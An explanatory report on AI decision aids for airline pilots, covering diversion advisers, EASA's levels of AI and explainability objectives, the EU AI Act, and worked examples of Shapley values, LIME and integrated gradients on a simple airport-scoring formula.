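# Explainable AI and AI alignment methods on the flight deck, and where they fall short

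## Decision aids on the flight deck and what can go wrong with them

A decision aid is a system that informs or advises an aircraft's pilots but leaves the decisions to them. Airliners have carried such aids for decades, such as terrain warnings, traffic displays and computers that predict the fuel left on arrival. Manufacturers, research centres and start-ups are now building aids that rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on machine learning, in which a program fits its parameters to example data. Two fields of research are relevant to whether pilots can use these newer aids safely. Explainable AI offers techniques for showing a person why a system produced a given output, and alignment research offers techniques for making a system pursue what its users want. Both fields developed largely outside aviation, where regulators demand unusually strong evidence before equipment may be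 used on passenger flights.

### How a crew decides

Two pilots operate an airliner. The pilot flying controls the flight path, usually through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring works the radio, reads checklists and cross-checks the other's actions. One of them is also the pilot in command. That pilot has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for its operation, as the aviation news service The Air Current explains in a report on cockpit automation.

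Written procedures cover most of the foreseeable trouble. For the rest the crew has to work out an answer, and a diversion (a landing at an airport other than the planned destination) often falls into this group. Many European airlines teach a routine for such cases called FORDEC, also written FOR-DEC. Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, trace it to a working group that Lufthansa set up in autumn 1992 with the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Hörmann (1994), in *FOR-DEC*, presented it as a framework for training airline pilots. In a medical diversion its six steps run roughly as follows:

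1. Facts: what is the matter? A passenger has chest pain, and the destination is two hours away.
2. Options: which airports could the crew reach, and could the flight continue?
3. Risks and benefits: what speaks for and against each?
4. Decision: which one will it be?
5. Execution: who flies, who calls air traffic control, who briefs the cabin?
6. Check: is the plan still sound?

The hyphen in FOR-DEC stands for a pause before the decision, when the crew asks whether anything is missing. According to BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation authority, other mnemonics such as DECIDE and 3P describe essentially the same cycle.

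One accident shows why airlines want a routine. On 12 July 2000 the landing gear of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, from Crete to Hannover, would not retract after take-off. Flying with the gear down burned far more fuel than planned, so the crew chose Vienna as an alternate. When the copilot's calculations showed less fuel than expected, they did not reconsider their options. They kept to Vienna and passed over airports where they could have landed. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to the ground 600 metres short of the runway. A few people suffered minor injuries.

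The evidence for FORDEC is thin. Soll and colleagues found no evaluation of any such model in real flying, and their survey reached only 14 German-speaking pilots. Eleven of them praised its clear structure, but eight thought it counterproductive when time is short or only one solution is in sight. An Airbus A320 instructor had also complained that pilots use it "rather as a justification of a decision". Similarly, the reasons a machine displays can justify its output without being what produced it.

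### Written rules and trained components

In conventional automation, engineers write the rules. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for example, lands a small aircraft when the pilot no longer can, and it chooses the diversion airport itself. Garmin first obtained certification for it in 2020. The Air Current describes Autoland's selection method as an explainable algorithm that weighs fixed characteristics, such as runway dimensions, and changing ones, such as wind and precipitation. If the system picks a surprising airport, an engineer can trace the choice to a rule that somebody wrote and tested.

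A trained component offers no such trail. Its developers choose a model structure, a set of examples and a measure of error, and an optimisation routine then sets thousands or even billions of parameters to reduce that error. The resulting model may rank airports very well, but nobody wrote down how much a wet runway should count. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) identifies training on data, and the resulting flexibility, as the difference from older assistance systems. This flexibility doesn't require the system to keep learning in flight, since developers can freeze the parameters before delivery.

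Marketing terms blur the distinction somewhat. According to the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025), Honeywell advertises "deterministic AI" for its Anthem avionics, meaning systems that always give the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A neural network with frozen parameters can meet that definition. Repeatability makes testing easier, but it doesn't explain why the system produced a particular output.

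*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on safety assessment for large aircraft, classes a system as "conventional" only if its function, technology and intended use all match, or closely resemble, those of approved systems in common use. A machine-learning system that advises pilots on diversions would not qualify, because it would fail at least the technology criterion.

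### What exists in late 2026

Much of the work is still academic, and a good part of it is not about advising pilots. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 studies, 93 of them on flight operations. Of the 175, 59 assessed people's workload, fatigue or attention, 54 dealt with accidents, and 62 designed systems for safer operation, including warnings, advisories and virtual copilots.

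The diversion advisers are demonstrators, concepts and one product whose developers are seeking funding. DLR has built a demonstrator, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which helps pilots choose an airport in a mid-flight emergency. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) also describes it as a research platform. Embraer and Thales have worked with research partners in Bordeaux on a re-routing assistant, which *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) presented as a concept under development.

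FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, organises operational information for the crew, compares options and points out uncertainty. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was one of ten finalists in the "AI Olympics" held by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in September 2026. Developers entered by questionnaire, EASA accepted only the first 50 entries, and conference visitors voted on the medals. Reaching the final brings publicity but does not mean that EASA has approved the system. Kairós Aeroespacial's flyer for investors, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, calls the system the first of its kind in the world and reports validation in an A350 full flight simulator. The flyer gives no results from that validation and lists certification among the things the company wants money for.

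Broader cockpit assistants have reached trials. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed AIR-DA, which follows the radio exchange with air traffic control and helps the pilot carry out taxi instructions and clearances. It also supports decisions in cruise and preparation for landing. DLR (2025) tested it in a simulator with 21 commercial pilots, who handled three flight situations, each once with the assistant and once without, while researchers recorded eye movements, workload and the pilots' strategic decisions. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) covers a different assistant, DARWIN, which four test pilots flew in a four-seat Pipistrel in May 2025. In one simulated emergency, a passenger fell ill and the assistant took over tasks such as suggesting a diversion. Four flights can establish that the system works in the air, but they provide almost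 no evidence of how often it would fail.

Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, lists two aids that companies are bringing to market for private and business flying. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards and help prevent collisions, and a similar neural network can search the image for a runway during an approach. Merlin Pilot acts as a virtual safety pilot, and its maker wants it to fly autonomously later. Honeywell's Anthem predicts what the pilot is about to enter, such as a radio frequency, and the company expects it to manage whole phases of flight if regulators allow it. Some products that vendors call aviation AI are not used in the cockpit. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports that the company's new agents start with crew scheduling and disruption management.

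Regulators are slow to approve even narrow functions. In 2021, Embraer applied to add an automated take-off system to its E195-E2 jet. The system automates flight control and gives no advice. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed criteria for certifying it only in October 2026, because existing rules assume that a pilot flies the take-off by hand. EASA has proposed but not yet adopted general rules for AI that assists people or works with them (Levels 1 and 2 in its scheme).

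### A medical diversion in one formula

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill in cruise and an adviser scores each airport within reach by the function

f = 0.1 + 0.6·R·W + 0.2·M

R is 1 if the runway is adequate for the aircraft, W is 1 if the weather is above minima (the lowest cloud and visibility in which the crew may land), and M is 1 if a hospital is near. Otherwise each is 0. Airport A has all three and scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. Airport B has the runway and the weather but no hospital nearby, and scores 0.7, so the adviser recommends A.

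Because R and W are multiplied, an airport gets the 0.6 only if both its runway and its weather are suitable. A long runway in fog adds nothing to the score, and neither does a short runway in sunshine. An unusable airport next to an excellent hospital therefore scores 0.3, well below B, as a crew would want.

The function f is invented and far simpler than any real model. It leaves out flying time, fuel, terrain and the patient's condition, and it reduces weather to yes or no. A trained network might contain a similar relation, but spread over so many parameters that no one could find it by inspecting them. The reader knows exactly how f computes each score, so they can check any explanation against that calculation.

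### Explanation, faithfulness and alignment

An explanation is information that tells a person why a system produced a given output. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) stresses that developers want to see a model's internal workings while other users need something else, and a pilot with a sick passenger may have time to read only one line. The paper also distinguishes models that a person can follow directly, such as a short formula or a decision tree, from opaque models, for which developers use post-hoc techniques that compute an explanation after the fact.

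An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the output. "A rather than B, because A has a hospital nearby" is faithful to f, since M accounts for the whole difference of 0.2. "A rather than B, because A is closer" is unfaithful, since f does not include distance. This error is hard to notice because A may really be closer, and a captain may find the explanation sensible. A recommendation can still be bad when its explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation can be most valuable in that case, because it shows the bad reason to someone who can recognise it.

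Alignment is how well a system's goals match what its users and operators intend, within safety limits. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* examines a diversion assistant that takes a high-level goal from the pilot, such as conserving the crew's mental capacity, keeping passengers comfortable or protecting the airline's profitability. These goals can easily favour different airports in the same situation, so someone has to choose the goal before the assistant can identify the best airport.

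In their joint position paper from late 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA) ask that AI present options and never a fixed outcome. They also ask that it show how it selected those options and with what confidence.

### Four failures

Suppose fog has closed airport A since the last weather report. W should now be 0, which would give A a score of 0.3, below B's 0.7, but the adviser still shows 0.9 for A. This output is wrong because of a fault in the data or the model. If the crew looks up the current weather and chooses B, the error has taken some of their attention and perhaps a minute.

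If the crew accepts a wrong output, the aircraft heads for an airport where it cannot land, which uses up fuel and delays the patient's care. ECA and IFALPA warn of over-reliance on automation, and add that an AI system outside its operational design domain (the range of conditions it is meant for) may offer made-up solutions without alerting the user. An explanation that showed the age of the weather report could help the crew catch the error, but a fluent explanation that omitted it could make them more likely to accept the output.

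The crew can also reject a correct output. Suppose the weather at A is fine and the adviser recommends A, but the captain goes to B because he knows B well and the screen gives no reason for A. The patient then lands without a hospital nearby. Calibrated trust lies between these two errors. It means relying on a system only as much as it is reliable in the situation at hand, and no less.

Last, an output can serve the wrong goal. If the airline had defined M as 1 wherever it holds a ground-handling contract, and it held one at B but not at A, B would score 0.9 and A would score 0.7. Even with current data, correct arithmetic and a crew that followed the advice, the patient would end up at the wrong airport. The aid would pass every test that compared its outputs with the airline's specification. Studies with pilots might also miss the fault unless the display clearly showed what M meant.

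### How severe, and how rare

Regulators require more evidence when a fault could do more harm. The FAA sorts failure conditions on large aircraft into five classes by severity and sets how rare the three most severe must be.

| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | None |
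| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possibly injuries | Remote: not expected in the life of any one aircraft, but possibly several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; a crew too burdened to work reliably; or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of the whole fleet |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of the whole fleet |

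The usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition on a transport aircraft is a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this from an overall objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can occur at only a hundredth of that rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to demonstrate by test flying, so engineers argue for the figure by analysing components, backups and their independence from one another. The FAA also asks them to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic.

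This reasoning suits parts that break. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, and relies on disciplined development to find and remove errors. A network that misjudges a rare combination of runway and weather is still operating as trained, with no broken component whose failure rate an engineer could look up.

The severity class also depends on how people use the system. If the airport adviser goes blank, the crew works through FORDEC unaided, and the effect is probably minor. If it recommends a fogbound airport to a crew short of fuel, the effect could be far worse. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability for Autoland than for airliner landing systems by arguing that a flight with incapacitated pilots has poor prospects anyway. On 20 December 2025, a King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through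 23,000 feet over Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver, its first landing in a real emergency. The two pilots had put on their oxygen masks and stayed fully conscious, but chose to leave Autoland on, so the assumption that it would be used only when pilots were incapacitated did not hold. A severity class based on a system being "advisory only" could likewise be wrong if crews use the system in ways the classification did not assume.

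## What regulators ask an explanation to do

Severity classes rank a system by the harm its faults could do. For systems that learn from data, EASA adds a second ranking, by how much of the deciding and acting passes from a person to the machine. This second ranking determines whether the maker must give the pilot an explanation. The most useful account of what the explanation should achieve is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance. EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects, but does not guarantee that a company following it will obtain approval.

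### Levels of AI

The lowest level in Issue 2 is Level 1. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that works in the background with no user and no link to a decision.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No user involved | Processing sensor data that no user sees directly |
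| 1A | Helps a person acquire or analyse information | Full | A camera system that points out other aircraft |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | An assistant that proposes the best diversion |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and takes decisions that the person can check one by one | Full | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach |
| 2B | Takes and carries out some decisions itself, sharing tasks flexibly with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot beside a single pilot |
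| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person steps in when alerted | Limited | One operator on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | Fully autonomous flight |

The applicant (the company seeking approval) assigns the whole system one fixed level, the highest that any of its functions reaches. When in doubt, the applicant must assume the higher level.

If the airport adviser used a trained model to forecast the weather at each airport within reach and listed the airports by distance, it would be Level 1A, because it would only predict and organise information. Ranking the airports by the score f would move it to Level 1B, because it would then support a choice between options. It would stay at Level 1B even if it displayed only the two best airports.

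The boundary with Level 2A is less clear. Suppose the captain accepts airport A and the adviser then enters the new route by itself. EASA places the automatic execution of a plan at Level 2A even when a person made the decision. But it also notes that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically without changing its level. The rule about doubtful cases would put such an adviser at Level 2A, where it must meet more objectives.

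EASA ties the need for explanation to how much the system changes the pilot's work. At Level 1A the pilot does the same job with better information, so EASA considers the existing rules for flight-deck design sufficient. Those rules require a design that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps the crew manage the errors that still occur. At Level 1B the system proposes what to do, and EASA's example is a "cognitive assistant" that provides the optimised diversion option. The pilot still has to decide, and has little basis for judging the option if the screen shows only the name of an airport. At Level 2B the pilot and the system may have to resolve disagreements to reach a common plan, which takes more explanation, while at Level 3B there is no user to receive one.

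Starting the explanation requirements at Level 1B leaves a gap. A trained model that predicted the fuel remaining on arrival would count as Level 1A, because a prediction only adds to the information on display. Yet a crew could choose its diversion airport based on that number alone, and Issue 2 would require no explanation to the pilot beyond what existing display rules call for. EASA separates the two levels by whether the output is information or options, not by how much a decision depends on it.

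### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. What EASA calls "development and post-ops" explainability is for developers, certification staff and accident investigators, who all want technical detail. Operational explainability is for end users, including the pilot.

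An engineer checking the airport adviser would want to see all of f, including the multiplication of R and W. Three yes-or-no inputs give only eight cases, so the engineer could calculate every score and confirm that no unusable airport scores higher than a usable one. EASA calls this a global explanation because it concerns the model itself. The captain with a sick passenger needs a local explanation, which concerns a single output, in this case why the adviser recommended A and not B on this flight.

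For the engineering audience, the applicant first lists who needs explanations and why (objectives EXP-01 and EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the trained model and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant documents its methods. EXP-04 to EXP-09 cover confidence, monitoring and recording.

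Engineers and investigators need explanations at every AI level, with the depth depending mainly on how critical the system is. The explanation a pilot needs depends strongly on the AI level. A Level 1A traffic detector may therefore need a thorough technical explanation but no new explanation in the cockpit. For both kinds of explanation, EASA requires learning assurance first, meaning the planned activities that give confidence in a trained component, because it considers explainability impractical without that confidence.

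### Eight objectives for the pilot's explanation

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 describe what the pilot should get. For most of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a first indication of how an applicant could meet the objective.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Characterise the need for explanation of each output relevant to the user's task | None |
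| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | The user perceives the explanation correctly, understands it in context and can act on it |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant, so that the user can judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Six suggested kinds of content |
| EXP-13 | Set the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail | Depends on the user's expertise, the situation and the user's trust |
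| EXP-14 | Let the user adjust the detail, where the system can be customised | Designer's default, user's preset or automatic adaptation |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation becomes available | Before the operation, or before, during or after a decision or action |
| EXP-16 | Give an explanation, or more detail, on request | Shared with EXP-15 |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | None |

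Relevance is the most demanding of these to design for. "A rather than B, because A has a hospital nearby" is clear enough for EXP-11, but the captain may need more in order to judge whether A is the right choice. EASA's six suggestions would add the following to the adviser's display:

- The goal. The adviser is looking for the best care for the patient, and the display would state what M stands for.
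- The background of the training. A model trained on summer flights over Europe may be a poor guide to a Canadian winter.
- The usual way of reasoning, either as the logic of the inference or as the weight of each factor.
- The circumstances considered. The adviser used runway, weather and hospital, so the captain knows to think about flying time himself.
- Any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk.
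- The sources of the data, such as which weather report the adviser used.

Developers can display the goal and the data sources without analysing the model. The weights are harder to display, even for a formula as simple as f. Because f multiplies R by W, "the weight of the runway" has no single value, and any method that reports one number per factor needs a rule for dividing the 0.6 between runway and weather.

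### Detail, attention and time

EASA warns that a detailed explanation can give the pilot the best understanding but carries a "significant cognitive cost" and can slow the crew down when the situation is critical. A terse one may not tell the pilot enough to use the output well. EASA calls for a trade-off but does not say how much detail is right. An experienced user may need less than a novice, and the crew can take in more during a quiet cruise than in an emergency.

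EASA's third factor, trust, is questionable as a design rule. EASA observes that users who trust a system might accept less detail, while those with little trust might ask for more. This plausibly describes what pilots would ask for, but a display built to match would give the least information to the crew most likely to accept a wrong output. In the fog example, the captain who over-trusts the adviser is the one who most needs to see the age of the weather report. EASA does warn in its 2026 conference paper that people may over-trust or under-trust AI outputs, and it notes in Issue 2 that an explanation reporting a malfunction will not increase trust.

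If the system customises explanations under EXP-14 by adapting the amount of detail to the circumstances, it may give different reasons for the same recommendation on two flights. Pilots would have to learn both versions, and the applicant would have to test both.

EASA counts what pilots learn in training about how the system works as "latent explainability", because it lets them work out for themselves why an output appeared. In flight, EASA says an explanation should come before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, if an AI system could lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, since the gear changes the aircraft's performance and a surprise could startle them. Other explanations can wait, and in a time-critical situation EASA sees "no need or benefit" in giving one in real time.

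This is in tension with EXP-13, which calls for concise explanations in time-critical situations. Both can apply if a crew gets one line when it has a few seconds to read and nothing when it has none, but Issue 2 sets no threshold. The timing scheme also refers to decisions and actions taken by the AI, but a Level 1B adviser makes no decisions. The captain decides after the advice arrives, so an explanation that appears after that decision can help in a debriefing but not in choosing the airport. With smoke in the cabin and no time to read, the crew would have to accept or reject airport A based on its training and its general trust in the adviser. Training would then have to cover the adviser's limitations, such as the absence of terrain and fuel from f.

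Under EASA's objective HF-05, a Level 2B system should recognise a poor strategy in a complex situation, propose a better one and make its reasons available to the user, who may reject the proposal. EASA reasons that people under stress and high workload can fix on one solution and stop considering others, much as the Hapag-Lloyd crew kept to its plan to land at Vienna. The system should compare the alternatives in operational terms such as time, workload and distance flown. A crew can check some of these figures against its own instruments, which is valuable because the system could also persuade it to adopt a bad plan.

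### Validity without a test

EXP-17 is one sentence: for each output relevant to the task, the applicant "should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA lists validity, understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness as five attributes meant to make explainability measurable or at least assessable. It provides no means of compliance, metric or pass mark for validity, whereas a limit on failure rates gives engineers a known target.

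EXP-17's requirement that an explanation be valid can also be read in two ways. If "valid" means only that the stated facts are correct, "A rather than B, because A is closer" passes whenever A is closer. If the explanation must also be faithful to f, it fails when f chose A for some other reason. Only the second reading would rule out such an explanation. The other seven objectives would not, because the sentence is clear and short, can appear on time, and would probably seem relevant to a captain. Pilots rating explanations in a simulator might even prefer it to the true one.

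A faithfulness test for f is easy to sketch. If the hospital is the reason for choosing A, removing it should remove A's lead. Setting M to 0 does this, lowering A's score from 0.9 to 0.7, level with B. Moving A further away changes nothing, so distance cannot be the reason. For a network with hundreds of interacting inputs, someone would have to decide which inputs to change and by how much, how to keep the altered cases realistic, and what share of failed checks is acceptable, none of which Issue 2 specifies.

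EASA does not prescribe a technique either. Under EXP-03, it points to methods collected in a 2021 study with the avionics company Daedalean. The methods for explaining single outputs include local approximation (fitting a simple model around one case), displays of a network's internal activations, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. EASA calls this material illustrative because it applies particularly to networks that process images. An airport adviser works mostly on numbers and categories, so local approximation suits it best of these methods. EASA expects better practices to emerge from research and may then add objectives. Until it does, an applicant has to choose its own method, produce its own evidence that the method is valid, and persuade EASA to accept both.

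### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it consists of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Acceptable means of compliance carry more weight than the "anticipated" ones in Issue 2, because EASA recognises them in advance as a way to meet a requirement. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the areas covered. The comment period closed early in 2026.

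The proposal keeps the central idea of Issue 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes a framework for all aviation sectors that classifies AI systems by their authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. Explainability remains part of the framework, and its scope appears to be widening. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show EASA moving questions about how people interact with AI from the ethics assessment into explainability, and moving over-reliance into human factors. Over-reliance would then be a design issue that testers can look for in a simulator.

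EASA also presents NPA 2025-07 as its answer to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III, Section 2. The Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that detailed aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. Two of the requirements directly concern explanations. Article 13 requires enough transparency for those who deploy a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to disregard an output and an awareness of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article contains a measure of faithfulness, which EXP-17 also lacks.

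The Act does not ban language models from safety-critical systems, although a 2025 article claimed that it does. Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, but it does not exclude any type of model from aircraft. Under aviation rules, a language model used as a safety component would have to meet the same high-risk requirements as any other AI. EASA is also preparing for language models. Waller's slides list them among the technologies that need guidance, under hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit logic or knowledge.

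The Act's timetable has changed since EASA published the NPA. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the Act and the basic aviation regulation. The deadline for high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Other new provisions have applied since 2 December 2026, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports. These dates alone don't require manufacturers to put an explanation on a pilot's screen, because that depends on aviation rules still to come.

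EASA's newest technical guidance is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 2 covered only models trained on fixed data sets. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends to Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that EASA keeps the division between explanations for engineers and explanations for users, and opens the way to language models under strict limits on how critical their function may be. A scheme designed for image networks would then have to cover systems that produce fluent reasons of their own, which makes a test of validity even more important.

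In September 2026 EASA still described the requirement in general terms. Its conference paper says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they deal with explanations, alerts, override and training, and whether the role they expect of the human is realistic in abnormal operations.

EASA plans a second proposal that would connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year, and Ryan reported in September that EASA was moving toward domain-specific requirements. The agency's own list of recent AI work that month did not include the second proposal. EASA intends the rulemaking to cover the aircrew regulations and all related certification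 specifications, which would govern a diversion adviser and the training of its users. In parallel, industry is writing a standard, ED-324, from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for it.

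## Feature attribution with Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients

EASA lets applicants choose how to explain a single output. Feature attribution is an obvious choice for a model that works on numbers and categories. It gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for the output. A cockpit display could show these shares as three bars labelled runway, weather and hospital. Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients are three of the best-known methods, and all are post-hoc. The airport adviser is small enough that a person can check each method by hand.

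### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in 1953 for cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. The players join one at a time, and each receives whatever the total rises by on joining. Since that amount depends on who is already there, the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to the predictions of models from 2010, with inputs as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The share of input i is

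φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum is over every group S of inputs without i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A model cannot run with inputs missing, so someone has to supply stand-in values. The simplest source is a baseline, one fixed reference case, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Take an imaginary airport with R = W = M = 0 as the baseline. It scores 0.1 and airport A scores 0.9, which leaves 0.8 to divide. Switching the inputs from the baseline's values to A's in each of the six possible orders gives:

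| Order | Runway adds | Weather adds | Hospital adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, weather, hospital | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runway, hospital, weather | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hospital, runway, weather | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weather, runway, hospital | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Weather, hospital, runway | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hospital, weather, runway | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 0.6 always goes to whichever of runway and weather comes second, so averaging splits it equally.

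The weather's share of 0.3 is part of a correct division of the 0.8, but it does not predict how far A's score would fall if fog closed in. Fog would remove the whole 0.6 and leave A at 0.3. A captain who sees "weather 0.3" might instead subtract 0.3 from 0.9 and expect A to score 0.6, only a little below B's 0.7. Losing the runway alone would also lower the score by 0.6, and losing the hospital alone would lower it by 0.2. The three losses add up to 1.4, so no method whose shares must add up to 0.8 can report all three.

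Shapley values became popular in machine learning through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a sum of one number per input. They then proved that only Shapley values give such a sum with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and a starting value add up to the model's output.
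- Missingness: an absent input gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

The theorem applies once someone has decided what stands in for a missing input. It does not settle that decision.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Three inputs give eight groups to evaluate, but thirty give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the shares from a sample of groups by fitting a weighted linear model, a step central to LIME.

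### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case. LIME approximates it there in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. Airport A has its runway, weather and hospital all present.
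2. Make many altered copies by switching parts off at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original x, such as π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs and display its coefficients.

The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where the penalty Ω keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing at most ten inputs.

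The airport example needs no sampling because a linear model can be fitted to all eight combinations of inputs. If all combinations count equally, a fit with a constant term gives 0.3 for runway, 0.3 for weather and 0.2 for hospital, the same as the Shapley values. If each switched-off input halves a combination's weight, runway and weather rise to 0.4 each. If it cuts the weight to a tenth, they rise to about 0.55. As the neighbourhood narrows, both approach 0.6, the amount by which f would fall in fog. The hospital stays at 0.2 throughout because M is a separate term in f.

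LIME's answer therefore depends on the width σ, which f does not determine. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights and penalty by rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP instead uses the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. This removes the arbitrary width, but in the airport example it returns the weather's coefficient to 0.3.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing the user the result, which would be a sensible addition to any cockpit display based on LIME.

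### Integrated gradients

A neural network offers a shortcut, because software can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the case itself can mislead, however. If a score climbs with runway length up to 2,000 metres and then levels off, its gradient at 3,000 metres is zero, as if length did not matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

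IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

To apply integrated gradients to the airport, we treat R, W and M as continuous. From the all-zero baseline, all three inputs equal α as α grows from 0 to 1. The gradient for the runway is 0.6·W, which equals 0.6·α on this line, so the runway's share is the integral, 0.3. Weather gets 0.3 in the same way. The gradient for the hospital is always 0.2, so its share is 0.2. Halfway along the line, the method evaluates an airport that doesn't exist, with half an adequate runway and weather that is half above minima, and f gives it 0.35. This is less of a problem for real inputs such as runway length or cloud height, which do vary continuously.

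Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and both baselines at zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. A diversion adviser could easily contain this function, for instance by scoring each airport on the smaller of its fuel margin and its runway margin. A captain would probably want to hear only about the smaller margin.

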